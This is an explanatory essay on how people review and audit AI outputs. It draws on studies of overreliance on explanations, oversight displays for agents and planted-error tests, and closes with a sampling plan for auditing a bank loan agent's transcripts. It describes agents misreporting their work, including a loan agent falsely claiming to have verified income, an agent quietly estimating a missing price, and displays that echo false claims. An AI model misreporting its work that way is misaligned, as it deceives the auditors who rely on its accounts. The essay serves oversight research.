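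Expertise doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In 2020, researchers observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

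Explanations that make a reader more likely to accept an AI's verdicts, right or wrong, can be tolerable in ordinary work but bad for an audit. Suppose an AI reviewer is right about 80 of 100 transcripts, and explanations raise the reader's acceptance rate from 80% to 90% for both right and wrong verdicts. The reader then accepts 72 correct verdicts instead of 64, and 18 wrong ones instead of 16. The reader makes fewer mistakes overall, but an auditor whose job is to find the 20 wrong verdicts catches two instead of four.

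*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on 122 low-confidence questions, seeing the model's output made people much more accurate where the model was right but no more accurate where it was wrong. The model got 76 of the questions wrong, and on those, people adopted its answer more often than not.

### Reading a model's reasoning

An explanation that leaves out an important step seems to be especially hard to fault. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short scenario and a model's moral judgement about it, with written reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained one planted error. The workers then said whether they saw a factual or logical error:

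| Planted error | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

The workers had the picture and the scenario, so they could have noticed what was missing. An auditor of the loan agent is in much the same position, because the form contains a postcode that the agent's reasoning never mentions. Since 15.5% of workers reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% may also have objected without noticing the omission.

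Workers who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and were somewhat less likely to report an error. An auditor who already thinks an applicant is a poor risk may therefore read the reasons for refusal less carefully. Moral judgements are an unusually hard test, though, because they often have no clear right answer to check the reasoning against.

The format of the reasoning also matters, and people are poor judges of which format helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave short solutions to maths, logic and factual problems, in six formats, to 50 people recruited in university classes. Some solutions contained one planted error for the participants to find.

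| Format | Preferred it overall | Saw an error in a sound solution | Found the step with the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little explanation | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

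The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants rated the format that used a series of smaller problems best for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. The percentages come from few judgements (95.5% is probably 21 out of 22), and the solutions averaged only about four steps. The results still give auditors a reason to test a report format on known errors before adopting it, instead of asking readers which one they like.

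A wrong explanation can do harm even when the verdict is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations and did worse on the task once they no longer had the AI. A bank inspector who reads hundreds of correct refusals with false reasons might likewise start to apply those reasons.

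### Checking an agent's work

Agents' records are much longer than these solutions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

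The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest to use, and the displays came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a reasonable process without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

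The third study built the checklist into a full display with links to the evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The green ticks may have encouraged this higher confidence, because they followed the agent's own account and so appeared even beside requirements the agent falsely claimed to have met. An AI-written summary of the loan agent's work could repeat a false claim about verified income in the same way.

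*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an actual audit. In it, 71 students, most with no experience of such work, looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant. They worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI helpers for 12 minutes. The helpers suggested attacks, judged the assistant's replies and drafted the reports.

The helpers raised the students' average success rate at provoking failures from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students submitted 150 of the 160 reports the helpers drafted without edits, and where the AI judge had flagged a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

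There are reasons to doubt that students agreed with the AI judge simply because it was right. It flagged 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, but only 51 counted as successful attacks in the study. The two figures may use different definitions of failure, but some students also complained that the judge flagged harmless conversations. Students rated 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone. Better attacks could explain part of that increase, and the study's results don't separate their effect from the judge's.

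### Auditors and other professionals

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. The experiments described here, on reasoning and agents' records, tested students, online workers and technology employees, none of whom faced the consequences of approving a bad loan agent.

Professionals may check more carefully because they have more at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The studies differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not explain the results.

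Experience doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The AI's recommendations led some of them to reject the decisions of a panel of human experts. The evaluators deferred to the AI even more when a recommendation came with a narrative explanation, including when the recommendation was wrong.

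Financial auditors can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. In research that the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, auditors received advice from a specialist who had relied on AI either heavily or lightly. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in both cases. Auditors who had first thought about their weakest skills discounted the advice that relied heavily on AI. The effect disappeared when auditors thought about their strongest skills instead. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, explains the discounting as a defence against feeling inadequate. An auditor who feels unqualified to assess a loan agent might therefore dismiss a sound AI report. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) points out that US inspectors have persistently found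 deficiencies in how auditors use specialists' work on complex estimates, so the difficulty is not specific to AI.

People may also prefer not to see an explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which participants received an AI's predictions of how likely borrowers were to default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A loan officer with a repayment target could have the same incentive, which is a good reason for someone outside the bank to read the explanations too.

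### When checking is cheaper than trusting

A reader who weighs up costs will check an account only if the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the cost of checking:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that the account is wrong, *L* is the loss if a mistake gets through, and *c* is the effort of checking. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* finds that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A useful explanation lowers *c*, while one that merely sounds convincing lowers *p*.

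*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of setting *p* too low, with an AI model rather than a person as the reviewer. The model reviewed draft briefs, and a wrong figure that reached the client counted as a loss of 600 minutes of work. Because 30% of the drafts were faulty, the expected loss from an unchecked draft was 180 minutes. When the experimenter told the model that only 3% were faulty, the expected loss appeared to be 18 minutes. The model then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it checked something in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

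The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

The best evidence that easier checking helps comes from Los Angeles, where court attorneys have about four minutes to check a debt collector's request for judgment against a defendant who hasn't responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that recommends whether each legal requirement is satisfied. The model first picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case files. Software looks for each one in the originals and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, with links to the highlighted passages.

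The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, each of whom reviewed 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt, which required finding a figure and confirming it elsewhere in the file. They also caught about 94% of the requests that asked for too much money, compared with 61% without the assistant. However, there were only 18 such cases, and the students had up to ten minutes per case, more than court staff usually get.

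The time savings were less clear for tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning and less searching. Some students followed the assistant's wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students answered correctly, but students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes.

An auditor can check whether the loan agent called the income tool by reading a few lines of the log, much as they can for the question about the debt's balance. A link to the log wouldn't settle whether the postcode influenced the refusal, because it could take the auditor only to the agent's own explanation.

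Links help only if people follow them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the display offered evidence, which they had not fully examined. Review software could record which links an auditor opened, so that a supervisor can tell which findings were checked.

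### Changing how people review

Under the AI Act, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, but they can do so without knowing which verdicts to doubt. A more concrete remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such functions reduce overreliance. The choice of method seems to matter, though *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found that only some of the differences in overreliance between methods were statistically significant. Participants also generally judged drafts with planted errors less accurately than sound ones.

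In the moral-judgement experiment by Park and colleagues, confident phrases in an account, such as "without doubt", lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error after reading the neutral version, only about 38% would after reading the confident one. Readers' trust in the model hardly changed, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the problem. An auditor could tell an AI reviewer to leave out such phrases. This is safer than having it add "probably" to every finding, because hedging would help only if doubtful findings got more of it than solid ones.

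Another option is to have two AI reviewers argue opposite sides, one that the loan agent misled the bank and the other that it didn't, with both citing lines from the transcript. The auditor would then have a specific disagreement to settle. None of the experiments above tested this, and it wouldn't help with a problem that both reviewers missed.

Planted errors can measure the attention of auditors, not just of participants in experiments. If a colleague slips ten faulty transcripts into the pile and the auditor catches seven, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. *Counting the Bandages* mentions the risk that planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. It also mentions that people are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. A pile with an unusually high share of planted faults could therefore make the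 auditor look more attentive than they normally are.

### An auditor with one page and 200 transcripts

Suppose an AI reviewer has examined 200 flagged transcripts from the bank's loan agent and written a one-page summary. The reviewer reports 40 cases in which the agent falsely claimed to have verified an applicant's income, dismisses the other 160 as false alarms and mentions no sign of discrimination. The auditor has 40 hours, but reading all 200 transcripts would take 100 hours at half an hour each.

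The auditor should read the transcripts before the summary. A colleague can draw 40 dismissed cases and 10 confirmed ones at random, add 10 with planted faults, then shuffle them and remove the AI's verdicts. The auditor reads all 60, which takes 30 hours, and writes down a verdict on each before seeing the AI's.

Most of this sample comes from the dismissed cases, because a wrongly dismissed case doesn't appear on the page. The sample has to be random, because whatever caused the AI reviewer's original errors would also affect its choice of cases.

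If the auditor finds four real cases in the sample of 40 dismissed cases, there are probably about 16 among all 160. The summary's total of 40 is then too low, and the auditor should ask for time to read the rest. If the auditor finds none, up to about ten of the 160 could still be real, at 95% confidence. That limit rises to about 15 if the auditor caught only seven of the ten planted faults.

Next, the auditor can read the summary and open the cited lines for the 30 confirmed cases that weren't in the sample, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. The auditor should start with cases that could change the audit's conclusion by themselves, such as one where a senior manager had already seen the false claim. For each case, the auditor should read the quoted message and also search the event log for the missing income check. The last five hours are for cases where the auditor and the AI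 reviewer disagreed.

The scanner didn't flag any of the bank's other 9,800 transcripts, so the auditor needs to draw a separate random sample from them. The summary doesn't mention discrimination, so the auditor has no line about it to open, but can check for it by running paired applications with different postcodes.
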